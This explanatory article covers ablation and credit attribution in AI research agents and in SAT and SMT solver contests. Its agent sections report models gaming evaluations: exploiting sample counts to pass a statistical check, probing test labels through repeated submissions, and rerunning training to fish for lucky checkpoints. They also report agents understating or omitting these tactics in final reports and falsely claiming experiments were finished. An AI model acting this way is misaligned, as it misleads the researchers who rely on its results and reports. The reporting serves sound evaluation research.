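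Of six models tested on the same 15 systems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per attempt and the other four ran at most one. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, but the extra money went to more uncontrolled tests, and only 15% of attempts at the larger budget included a controlled experiment.

Written instructions helped more. Given a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 of them per attempt, and they found exactly the right set of causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra was correct every time without the procedure. A reward for running ablations could therefore be paired with the procedure, though the newest models may not need it.

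Liu and colleagues also tested interpreting evidence separately from collecting it, which matters for grading. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a finished set of experiments for each of 15 systems. When the experiments held the other variables fixed, the model named exactly the right causes in 14 cases. When they didn't, it was right in only 9, often because it didn't notice that the evidence was bad, even though it could have requested better experiments.

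### Auditing a table with two missing rows

An auditor's main job is to notice bad evidence. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 small research tasks that people find easy and AI agents often get wrong. In one, the "ablation completeness audit", the agent is a co-author of a paper due in 18 hours and has 150 experiment logs and a draft of the ablation section. The system has three components: an attention mechanism (A), a way of combining different kinds of input, such as text and images (B), and an extra loss term (C). The draft reports accuracy for on/off combinations of the three, averaged over 25 seeds.

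There are eight combinations, and the draft has six:

| | B off, C off | B off, C on | B on, C off | B on, C on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 0.601 | 0.679 | missing | missing |
| A on | 0.780 | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.981 |
| Effect of A | 0.179 | 0.177 | unknown | unknown |

According to the draft, removing A causes a consistent drop "across all configurations", and A is the primary driver of performance. The first claim needs four comparisons, but the table has only two. Both were made with B off, so they don't show what A contributes when B is on, including in the finished system.

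The second claim is even weaker, because whether A matters more than B depends on the missing runs. The next table shows two sets of invented results for those runs. In one, the effects of A and B add up, and in the other, A and B are largely redundant, like the label filter and the loss term.

| | Effects add up | A and B redundant |
|---|---|---|
| B alone (invented) | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| B and C (invented) | 0.802 | 0.960 |
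| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| Leave-one-out effect of B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Add-one-in effect of A | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Add-one-in effect of B | 0.122 | 0.279 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.179 | 0.100 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.123 | 0.202 |

A ranks first on all three measures in the left column and B ranks first on all three in the right, yet both columns fit the six published numbers perfectly. More seeds wouldn't help, because 25 per combination is already plenty and the problem is which combinations the team ran.

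The missing rows don't prove that anyone hid a result. B might not work without A's output, in which case "B on, A off" can't be run and the draft should include that explanation. An auditor can establish that the rows are missing and that the claims depend on them, but would have to ask the people who ran the experiments whether the omission was deliberate.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal setup, passed 68.3% of all tasks. In the category that includes the completeness audit, which is about judging research in context, the same system passed 64.7% and the others between 44% and 59%. Wang and colleagues also report separate results for the ten tasks on which agents differed most. These include three tasks similar to the completeness audit, but not the audit itself. Counting four additional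 combinations with older models, 80% passed a task about discovering an interaction effect, 45% passed an audit of a reproduction, and 45% passed a check for inflated baselines.

In the completeness audit, agents had instructions to look for missing combinations. They did far worse on another task whose instructions didn't specify what to look for. In that task, they reviewed a manuscript with fabricated data, in which all the results ended in the same digit. Only Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code caught the pattern, while the others criticized minor weaknesses.

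### What a model-based grader could check

A short program can find missing rows by listing the eight combinations and comparing them with the logs, and it can also do the subtractions. The model only has to translate a sentence such as "A matters in every configuration" into the four comparisons it implies, which is close to the matching that AblationBench's judges do moderately well. The program and the model can split the work the same way when checking a draft against the experiments behind it. Wang and colleagues also have a task of this kind, in which the agent compares a cumulative table with the configuration files and logs.

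A model could also check whether an agent tested the components that someone had listed beforehand. At the agreement rates in AblationBench, though, a fair number of its individual decisions would be wrong. Those errors are tolerable when they average out over thousands of training examples, provided they don't consistently favor one kind of answer, but much less so when a single grade decides whether a paper is accepted or a payment is made.

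The evidence doesn't support letting a model decide whether an ablation was important enough, at least with the judges tested so far. The *ABGEN* judges rated almost everything highly, so a well-written ablation of a trivial part would probably pass. The fabricated data suggest that a general instruction to look for problems isn't enough. A grader should get specific questions, such as whether the ablated version was retuned, how many seeds each version had, and whether the other components stayed the same.

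The grader also needs to look at the experiments, not just the conclusion. In the simulated systems of Liu and colleagues, the two weakest models had settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causal links, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of cases. A grader that saw only their final answers would have rewarded those guesses as findings.

A fixed test used in place of a model judge can still misjudge a response. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a supervisor tells the agent to change a result from 0.71 to 0.85. Kimi K2.6 left the data alone and wrote that altering it would be scientific misconduct. It failed the test because the test searched for phrases such as "cannot" or "will not", and Kimi K2.6 had written "I did not make this change".

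None of these studies measured how accurate a judge remains when it grades an agent trained on that judge's grades. The planners in AblationBench had no chance to learn which plans the judges grade highly, whereas an agent trained with an attribution reward would have thousands of chances.

The strongest check is to rerun some of the ablations. Xia and colleagues report that the coding agents they compared with AblateCell often said they had finished when they hadn't, so a grader can't rely on an agent's claim that it ran an experiment. AblateCell used about $6 of model calls and 45 minutes per task, not counting training. A rerun that gives the reported number is strong evidence that the number is real. If the rerun fails, the problem may be with the rerun rather than the reported number, since AblateCell didn't complete about one task in nine.

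## Research agents rewarded only for the score

AblateCell and the planners in AblationBench were asked to work on ablations. A research agent is more often asked to raise a score, and it decides for itself whether to ablate anything. If raising the score required knowing which components work, an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final measured score, would produce good ablations as a by-product. Attribution would then not need a separate reward.

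Several experiments from 2026 show what agents do in that position. In each, the experimenters gave the agent its goal in the instructions and didn't train it on its results, so a model that had learned from thousands of rewarded attempts might behave differently.

### Fewest steps to a loss of 3.28

The most direct evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest created by Keller Jordan to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as possible. On one of its tracks, the architecture and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights), the schedules, the initial weights and some related hyperparameters. The winner reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

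Most entries start from an optimizer called Muon and add refinements, so a good recipe combines several small changes. The track is a natural test of whether agents ablate, because they can switch off nearly every change on its own and entries compete on a single number.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which two agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the track. Together they trained about 10,000 models, using about 14,000 hours on H200 graphics processors. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990.

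Both agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents lacked a good mental model of how components interact. About 5% of the runs, or roughly 500, were leave-one-out pruning. People seem to have prompted at least some of these, since the company thanks Jordan for an early reminder to do pruning rounds, which it calls "very useful".

In one especially thorough round on Claude's last recipe, the agent removed components and retuned some of the hyperparameters. The record improved by about 20 steps, a third of Claude's final lead over the human baseline. Prime Intellect credits the removal of components that were hurting the result, but some of the improvement may come from the new hyperparameters. Separating the two effects would require a run of the unpruned recipe with the same amount of retuning.

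Claude and Codex also sometimes tuned a new optimizer's special settings without first finding a suitable learning rate. They then dropped the optimizer because the result was poor. Prime Intellect gives Shampoo and SOAP as examples from the first round of runs. By the last round, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for some of the weights. The early rejection clearly wasn't a fair test, although SOAP may have needed the other changes in the later recipes to work well.

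Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. The loss often drops quickly near the end of the decay, and the ranking of two recipes can reverse then.

### Eighteen models and a stricter rule

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a much larger experiment on the same track, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200s, and the longest runs lasted about eight days. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy tricks from the contest's public submissions. They started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600.

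To claim a record, an agent had to run a script that trained a model with its recipe eight times, using seeds the agent couldn't change. A checking program accepted the claim only if the mean of the eight losses was below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 covers seed noise and reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. Prime Intellect chose such a strict rule because agents in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

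Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Kimi K3 52%. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from May, closed only 8%.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences between them mainly to how they ran their experiments. The stronger models re-ablated the whole stack each time they added a technique, and dropped whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization step had made them useless.

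The agents also returned to ideas that had failed. A negative result applies only to the recipe the agent tested, and Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting called β2 after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that were worse individually but better together. These are real cases like that of the difficulty ratings and the schedule. One of Fable 5's late retests gained 31 steps.

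Weaker models often abandoned a family of ideas after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful trick, because of its own scaling bugs. Weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone, though several combined might have set one.

Much of the difference came from how the agent handled noise. The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of seed noise and deliberately omitted the fact that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because graphics processors don't repeat their calculations exactly. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs the agent also discovered the omitted fact.

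That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on the same seed, as described in the first section, and find differences that would otherwise take several runs of each recipe to detect. But a component's effect can differ from seed to seed, so a precise comparison on one seed may still be a poor guide to the average over eight seeds.

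At least one agent wrote a short function that took the code of its current record and switched off part of the optimizer for one family of weights at a time. This gave it a series of ablations in a few lines. Keeping every version in one program also avoids the accidental differences that *ABLATOR* warns about.

Prime Intellect calls going back and retesting one of the key components of the stronger models' success. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it with an ablation. Fable 5 and Opus 5 presumably also write better code and choose better experiments, and any of these strengths could explain their lead. A cleaner test would run the same model on the same budget with and without permission to remove components. It would need many repetitions, because two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day of work.

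The two experiments also can't show how much agents improved between May and August. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May and 3,234 in August. In May it could read the human submissions and build on Claude's recipes, and it had much more time and occasional help from people. In August it had none of those advantages and had to pass a stricter check.

### When removing something pays

Together, the experiments suggest that an outcome goal can lead a capable agent to ablate, mostly because some components do harm. This incentive has a limit, which a hypothetical recipe of ten parts with additive effects can illustrate. Four parts help, two add ten steps each, and four do nothing. Testing each part by leave-one-out with three seeds takes 33 runs, including three of the full recipe. Removing the two harmful parts then saves 20 steps, and no other removal saves any.

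Removing the four idle parts doesn't reduce the step count, so an agent rewarded only for that count has no direct reason to remove them, or to run more seeds to find out whether they are idle or slightly useful. If it can't tell, keeping them is the safe choice. Its final recipe may have eight parts and score exactly the same as it would without the four idle ones.

How much a useless change hurts an agent's result depends on the score. This track counts training steps and doesn't limit how long each one takes, so a trick that doubles the training time without changing the number of steps doesn't affect the score. On the speedrun's original track, the score is the training time itself, so the same trick would double it, and an agent would have a strong reason to find and remove it.

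An agent also needs only the sign of an effect to decide whether to keep a part. It will keep a trick that saves 3 steps as well as one that saves 100. Accurately reporting how much each contributed takes more seeds than deciding to keep them, and an outcome reward gives no credit for the extra runs.

An agent can still benefit indirectly from removing components that don't improve the score. A shorter recipe has fewer settings to tune and fewer interactions, and knowing which tricks work helps in choosing the next one. Kimi K3's deletion of two useless mechanisms may be an example, since they apparently no longer affected the score much. But an agent will remove components for these reasons only if it plans far enough ahead, and the agents in May mostly didn't.

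A simple instruction can change the incentive. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, lets an agent edit the training code of a small language model in a short loop and keep the changes that improve the result. Karpathy's instructions also count removing code as a success if the result stays just as good. This gives the agent a reason to delete parts that don't help, but doesn't require it to state what the remaining parts contribute.

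### Credit that depends on when an idea arrived

An agent that keeps each successful change produces a list of changes with a gain recorded for each. This list is a cumulative ablation, in the order the agent tried the changes.

The autoresearch agent produced a list of this kind. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, for a total gain of around 11%, and Karpathy says that the changes stack. If the kept changes contributed equally, each would be worth about half a percent. If all 700 changes had been worthless and the agent had kept every one that passed a test at the 5% level, it would have kept about 35, so the number kept is weak evidence of how many are real. The combined gain is better evidence, but only for the set as a whole. Identifying the changes that contribute nothing would require testing another 20 recipes, each with one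 change removed, with enough seeds to detect an effect of half a percent.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a rare case in which the agent later retested its largest gain. For about ten weeks, a single agent worked on an unusual image classifier, a Transformer that compares the channels of an image representation rather than its positions. The agent changed one thing at a time, kept and built on the changes that raised accuracy, and reverted the rest.

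On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose by 26.92 points over the project. Safdar and Saadeldin credit 21.41 of those points (79.5%) to the first accepted change, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block. The agent's records allow three different estimates of that layer's effect on accuracy.

| Comparison | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
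| Layer added to the original baseline | 69.67% | 91.08% | 21.41 |
| Layer removed from the first two of three stages, next experiment | 89.97% | 91.08% | 1.11 |
| Layer removed everywhere, 38 experiments after it was added | 94.03% | 95.10% | 1.07 |

The last comparison may not be a clean ablation. Safdar and Saadeldin list it in one place as removing the feedforward layer and in another as "Deep pure CA", where CA stands for channel attention, so the agent may also have made the network deeper to compensate. If so, the 1.07 points measure the layer's advantage over extra depth, and deleting the layer alone would probably have caused a larger drop.

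Even so, a factor of 20 is hard to dismiss. By the time of the later test, the agent had added a shortcut path, a fourth stage and a better training recipe, and some of these probably do part of what the layer did at first. The baseline also matters. Feedforward layers are standard in Transformers, so the project began without an essential part, and almost any reasonable repair would have been credited with a large gain if the agent had tried it first. One idea produced four fifths of the gain in this sequence of experiments, but that share is not an estimate of how much the finished network would lose if someone removed the layer.

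The entries at the other end of the list are doubtful for a different reason. The agent accepted one change for a gain of 0.01 points and another for 0.02, which are differences of one and two images on CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't have the budget to repeat every accepted change with several seeds, so some of the accepted changes probably contribute nothing.

This agent did ablate without being told to. After nearly every success, it proposed an experiment to isolate what the new part contributed, as in the second row of the table. But it rarely went back to older parts, and it needed a human reminder to retune when it moved to a harder data set. Several of its earlier findings reversed after that. Turning off Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but turning a mild form of it back on gained 0.77 on CIFAR-100.

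The rule for accepting changes also prevented some discoveries. As Safdar and Saadeldin point out, an agent that reverts every failure can't combine two ideas that fail separately but would succeed together. Fable 5 could combine such ideas in the speedrun because Prime Intellect let it organize its own search.

The speedrun's public history has the same problem on a larger scale. On the original track, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Each record's speedup factor is the previous record's time divided by its own, and these factors multiply to the total. Records that imported a technique from a paper or library account for a factor of 6.7, records that adapted existing work for 3.0, and records that introduced a new idea for 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, imported techniques get 55% of the credit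 and new ideas about 14%.

These shares depend heavily on timing. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted known techniques, when the code was far behind the state of the art and large gains were easy. Muon was the only invention among those 20. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that it cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. That saving is more than four times as long as the entire run takes now, but it is a speedup of only 1.26 times. Later contributors tuned their own ideas around Muon, so removing it from the current recipe might slow the run by a much larger factor, which can't be worked out from the history of records.

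A history of records also includes the gains from parts that were later removed. Kimi K3's two deleted mechanisms would still appear there with the steps they once saved, although they contribute nothing to the final recipe.

An ablation of the current recipe can also mislead if the code doesn't do what people think it does. An AI agent working on the original track discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Anyone who had ablated that setting would have found no effect and might have concluded that it didn't matter.

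### What agents claimed and what checks found

A good score can also come from the search process itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a problem from AI safety research. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

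Wen and colleagues say that their agents usually ran extensive ablations as they worked and had already removed most of the parts that did nothing. They also tracked the complexity of the agents' methods by counting lines of code and having a model rate them. Complexity rose at first and then stayed nearly level while scores kept improving. This pattern fits regular pruning, but it would also appear if the agents had stopped adding parts and tuned the ones they had. A count of the ablation runs, like the one Prime Intellect made in May, would be more direct evidence.

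One of the best methods recovered 0.93 of the gap. It trains the model with 16 different seeds, gives more weight to labels that agree with the model's internal signals, refines each copy with a kind of evolutionary search, and averages the results after discarding outliers. Wen and colleagues report a single score for the whole combination. Averaging many copies often helps whatever the method, so comparing this one with a human-tuned method that uses the same averaging would be informative.

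The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, picked the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also worked out the correct labels of a few test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. They could do all this without knowing which components worked. These tactics also make gains harder to attribute, because part of the gain then comes from selection, which would not appear in a list of components.

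The methods had mixed results elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried another, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the larger model and don't consider the idea refuted.

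Agents behave differently when they have to persuade a reviewer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and six days on each to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed Claude's versions and firmly rejected both.

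One agent initially found that its method for steering a language model's personality beat a rival. After an automated reviewer scored its draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments, including one that gave the rival the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent dropped the claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results in either run. They describe the agents as starting with attractive claims and giving them up when the evidence went against them.

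Dropping a false claim is valuable, but the agents were much too quick to conclude that something has no effect. The other agent was trying to detect when data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal works, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An ablation that finds no difference has the same weakness if it uses too little data or too few seeds. Automated reviewers raised this objection too, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment.

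The clearest cases of false attribution come from a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The baseline was a method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Claude nor GPT had seen.

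On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the new mechanisms at length, although Owen and Bye found these mechanisms did little. The reports were not strictly false, but a reader would naturally credit the mechanisms with gains that came from older methods or luck.

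Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, also had attribution problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the human method and didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to the score.

Fable 5 also did best in the August speedrun. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the rules for counting a success probably explain part of the contrast. In the speedrun, rerunning a recipe on the same eight fixed seeds gives almost the same mean, so an agent gains more by looking for components that hurt the result than by repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 could choose among lucky runs and then explain the result in its own words. However, even the speedrun's rule checks only the recipe's overall result, so the checking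 program would have accepted the record even if Fable 5 had incorrectly described what every trick contributed.

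## Solver competitions that pay by marginal contribution

The speedrun rewards a recipe for its overall result. Some contests for problem-solving programs have instead scored each entrant by how much it adds to a combined system, so the official score is a leave-one-out effect.

The best-developed case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, or to prove that no such values exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking hardware and software, and researchers have held contests between solvers since the early 1990s. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scoring rule, PAR-2. A solver's score on a problem is its running time in seconds, or twice the time limit if it fails, which is 10,000 under the usual 5,000-second limit. The lowest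 score wins.

Solvers have different strengths, so a *portfolio* of several solvers can beat any one of them. A program called a selector picks the solver most likely to solve each new formula. In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) built such portfolios from entrants in the 2011 SAT competition. Their selector solved 80.8% of the randomly generated formulas, compared with 60.3% for its best single solver. The *virtual best solver*, an imaginary selector that always picks the right entrant, would have solved 82.2%.

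Ranking by solo performance undervalues a solver that succeeds where the others fail. A solver called Sol came 11th out of 24 in the competition on problems that people had designed to be hard, but when it was removed, the portfolio lost 8.1% of the problems that any component could solve. On problems from industrial and other applications, the portfolio lost only 0.4% when the competition's winner was removed, because similar solvers could replace it.

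The SAT competition had already tried to correct for this in 2005 and 2007 with "purse" scoring, which gave extra credit for problems that other entrants couldn't solve. In 2007 a solver called TTS won silver with 39 solved problems, ahead of a bronze medalist with 72, because it was the only entrant to solve 12 of those 39. The organizers dropped the system for the 2009 competition.

### Leave-one-out credit and near-copies

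Xu and colleagues proposed scoring each solver by how much the portfolio's performance drops when that solver is removed. This score can differ greatly from how often the portfolio uses the solver. On the random formulas, EagleUP solved just over half of the problems that the portfolio solved, but removing it reduced the portfolio's performance by only 2.2%, because other solvers of the same type could solve nearly all of the same problems.

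The weakness of marginal contribution as a measure is the redundancy problem described earlier with the label filter and the loss term. Two entrants, March_hi and March_rw, were versions of the same program with almost identical running times. Removing one lowered performance by 0.2% and removing the other had no effect, but removing both lowered it by 4.0%.

Suppose three solvers compete on 100 problems. A solves 60. A′, a lightly edited copy of A, also solves 60, including 59 of the same ones. B solves only 20, but neither A nor A′ can solve any of them. Together the three solve 81. Removing A loses one problem, removing A′ loses one, and removing B loses 20. If they split a prize in proportion to these effects, B gets 91% and A and A′ get less than 5% each, although removing both A and A′ would lose 61 problems.

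Entering A′ lowers A's share of the prize and raises B's. Without A′, A would have received 75% and B 25%. B's author would therefore benefit from entering a near-copy of A, even if the copy won almost nothing.

The selector can also distort the measurement. On the hand-designed problems, Xu and colleagues' selector used a solver called Glucose2 for only 0.5% of the solvable problems, yet removing Glucose2 reduced performance by 3.6%. With a perfect selector, removing it would have made no difference. Most of the 3.6% must therefore come from the rebuilt selector choosing worse among the remaining solvers, perhaps by chance. Training a selector adds noise to the comparison, much as changing the random seed does in an ordinary ablation.

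### Shapley credit, with and without dates

*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Shapley value as a remedy and recommended it for scoring SAT competitions. The paper used the virtual best solver, which avoids the noise from training a selector. Apart from a small bonus for speed, each solved problem is then worth one point, split equally among the solvers that can solve it. The shares are equal because the whole point goes to whichever of these solvers joins the portfolio first, and each is equally likely to be first.

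In the example, A and A′ solve the same 59 problems, and each also solves one that no other solver does. Each therefore gets 59/2 + 1 = 30.5 points, and B still gets 20.

The rule changed some rankings considerably. In the application track of the 2013 competition, minipure solved 156 problems, the third-lowest total of 28 solvers, but had the second-highest Shapley value. Most of its credit came from problems that few others could solve. It solved only one problem that no other solver could, so its leave-one-out effect was about one point, as it was for several other solvers.

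However, Shapley credit rewards copying. A′ took almost no new work but earns as much as A. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues raised a related objection in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (2018), that the ordinary Shapley value penalizes older solvers whose ideas later ones absorbed. Their *temporal Shapley value* averages only over orders in which older solvers join before newer ones. This amounts to a cumulative ablation in order of date, with Shapley averaging among solvers from the same year.

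| Points credited | A | A′ | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo performance | 60 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| Shapley value | 30.5 | 30.5 | 20 | 81 |
| Temporal Shapley value, A published first | 60 | 1 | 20 | 81 |

Kotthoff and colleagues applied the measure to SAT solvers from 2007 to 2014. On random formulas, the 2014 solver dimetheus ranked first by ordinary Shapley value but ninth by this measure, partly because strong early solvers could already handle many of the problems it solved. The 2007 solver March-KS rose from near the bottom to seventh.

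Accounting for dates solves the copying problem only when the copy comes from a later year, because solvers from the same year still split their credit. It also favors solvers from the first year of the data, which get credit for every problem they could solve, including any that older solvers could already solve. That probably helps explain why solvers from 2007 took the top three places, and why most of the leaders in a similar analysis of constraint solvers also came from the first year of its data.

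Once each solver has run on each problem, anyone can calculate what any subset of the solvers would have solved. Kotthoff and colleagues' calculations took seconds on a laptop. By contrast, testing each new combination of components in a training recipe requires another training run.

### The Sparkle SAT Challenge

In 2018 Chuan Luo and Holger Hoos, a coauthor of all three papers, made leave-one-out credit the official score of a contest. Their Sparkle SAT Challenge (2018) used the same test problems, time limit and PAR-2 rule as the main SAT competition that year, but combined all the entrants into one automatically built selector. Each solver's credit was

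credit(s) = log₁₀( PAR-2 of the selector without s / PAR-2 of the selector with every solver )

or zero if removing the solver didn't make the selector worse. Dividing by the sum of everyone's credits gave the solver's share. Instead of gold, silver and bronze, the entrants won slices of a single gold medal in proportion to their shares.

The organizers warned that entering several solvers with similar strengths would probably lead to a poor result, and they allowed each author at most three entries. The warning and the limit discouraged people from competing with themselves, but couldn't protect them if someone else entered a near-copy of their solver.

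Nineteen solvers were eligible for the medal. The table shows six of them.

| Solver | Solo PAR-2 score (rank) | Share of the medal (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat | 4,740 (1st) | 12.97% (1st) |
| ReasonLS | 4,775 (2nd) | 9.68% (2nd) |
| SparrowToRiss | 4,961 (3rd) | 1.37% (15th) |
| Lingeling | 5,461 (7th) | 1.32% (16th) |
| UPLS | 8,569 (16th) | 8.18% (5th) |
| probSAT | 9,041 (19th) | 6.99% (7th) |

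The two solvers with the best solo scores also contributed most, so the rule didn't reward solvers only for being different. Below them, the ranking by contribution differed greatly from the ranking by solo score. probSAT had the worst solo score but earned five times as much as SparrowToRiss, which had the third best. Dimetheus, which had led the 2014 random track by every measure that Fréchette and colleagues calculated, got nothing. The main competition's problems didn't include purely random formulas, so a specialist's credit depended heavily on which problems the organizers chose.

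The shares were also unstable. Before the deadline, the organizers published a Sparkle SAT Challenge leader board based on problems from earlier years. In its last update, Lingeling's share was 32.1% and CryptoMiniSat's was 1.4%. In the final, Lingeling's share fell by a factor of 24 and CryptoMiniSat's rose by a factor of nine. The test problems, the selector and some of the entrants had all changed, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. The selector evidently had some effect, since a perfect selector would have cut Lingeling's share on the leader board to 16.8%.

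Luo and Hoos used the same rule in a second contest, described in *Sparkle Planning Challenge 2019* (Luo, Vallati and Hoos, 2019). The entrants were planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. PROBE, fourth in the conventional ranking, came first with 34.8% of the credit. Kronk, third in that ranking, got 3.8%, although it had held 86.2% on an earlier leader board for the contest that didn't include PROBE.

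These shares depended on few problems. Each planner had 300 seconds per problem, and a failure counted as 3,000. According to the published credits, removing PROBE raised the selector's average from 880 to about 1,215, roughly as much as 11 more failures on the 100 test problems would. Removing Kronk raised it by about 32, roughly as much as one more failure, so a single problem was worth nearly 4% of the credit.

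Luo and colleagues argue that such contests encourage innovative techniques and give specialists more recognition. The results support the claim about recognition, but they can't show whether anyone built a different solver because of the rule.

### What later contests kept

The main SAT competition didn't adopt the rule. In 2018 its organizers encouraged entrants to join Sparkle as well, but ranked them by solo PAR-2. They ranked entrants by solo PAR-2 again in 2020, and Froleyks and colleagues calculated marginal contributions only in a later analysis. That year's rules also allowed portfolios of different teams' solvers in only one track, to encourage people to write new solvers.

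Contribution has lasted longer as a secondary prize. The annual contest for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas that include arithmetic, for instance, introduced a "largest contribution" ranking in 2019. The rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) keep this ranking and give first place to "the solver that would be most missed", measured by the share of the virtual best solver's results that would be lost without it. In the three-solver example, B would score 1 − 61/81, or 25%, and each copy about 1%. The contest still chooses its division winners by how many problems they solve.

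The 2026 rules also require anyone who enters a solver based on another team's to submit the original too, and the new version can win a division only if it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. This effectively requires an ablation of all the changes together, since the original is the new solver without them.

In a message to entrants, Yamada (2022) proposed a similar plan for the contest between programs that prove whether other programs eventually stop. Two of that year's five medals would go to the teams that did most to advance the state of the art. The organizers kept a record, called a virtual best solver, of the best result on each problem since at least 2018, so they could compare a team with past results as well as with its current rivals.

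Kotthoff was still arguing for Shapley scoring at a seminar on solver contests in October 2025. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues write in their report, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, that participants recognized no universal method for running a fair contest and thought good practice depended on a contest's goals.

### When fair credit rewards the worse choice

The contests take the solvers as given and only divide the credit, but people who know the rule for dividing it can choose what to build. In November, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) proved in *It Pays to Brag?* that several reasonable-looking conditions on credit can lead to a larger reward for the worse choice.

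In their model, a creator can reach a result by different routes, such as writing a piece of software from scratch or building on someone's library. Each route has a total value, and each group of contributors accounts for some of it. The creator picks a route, and a credit rule then divides credit among the creator and everyone else. No one's credit can be negative. The conditions are:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the value of the chosen route.
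- *Nullity*: someone who adds nothing to any route gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: the credit for two results taken together is the sum of the credits for each.
- *Submodularity*, a weaker substitute for additivity: overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when they are considered together.

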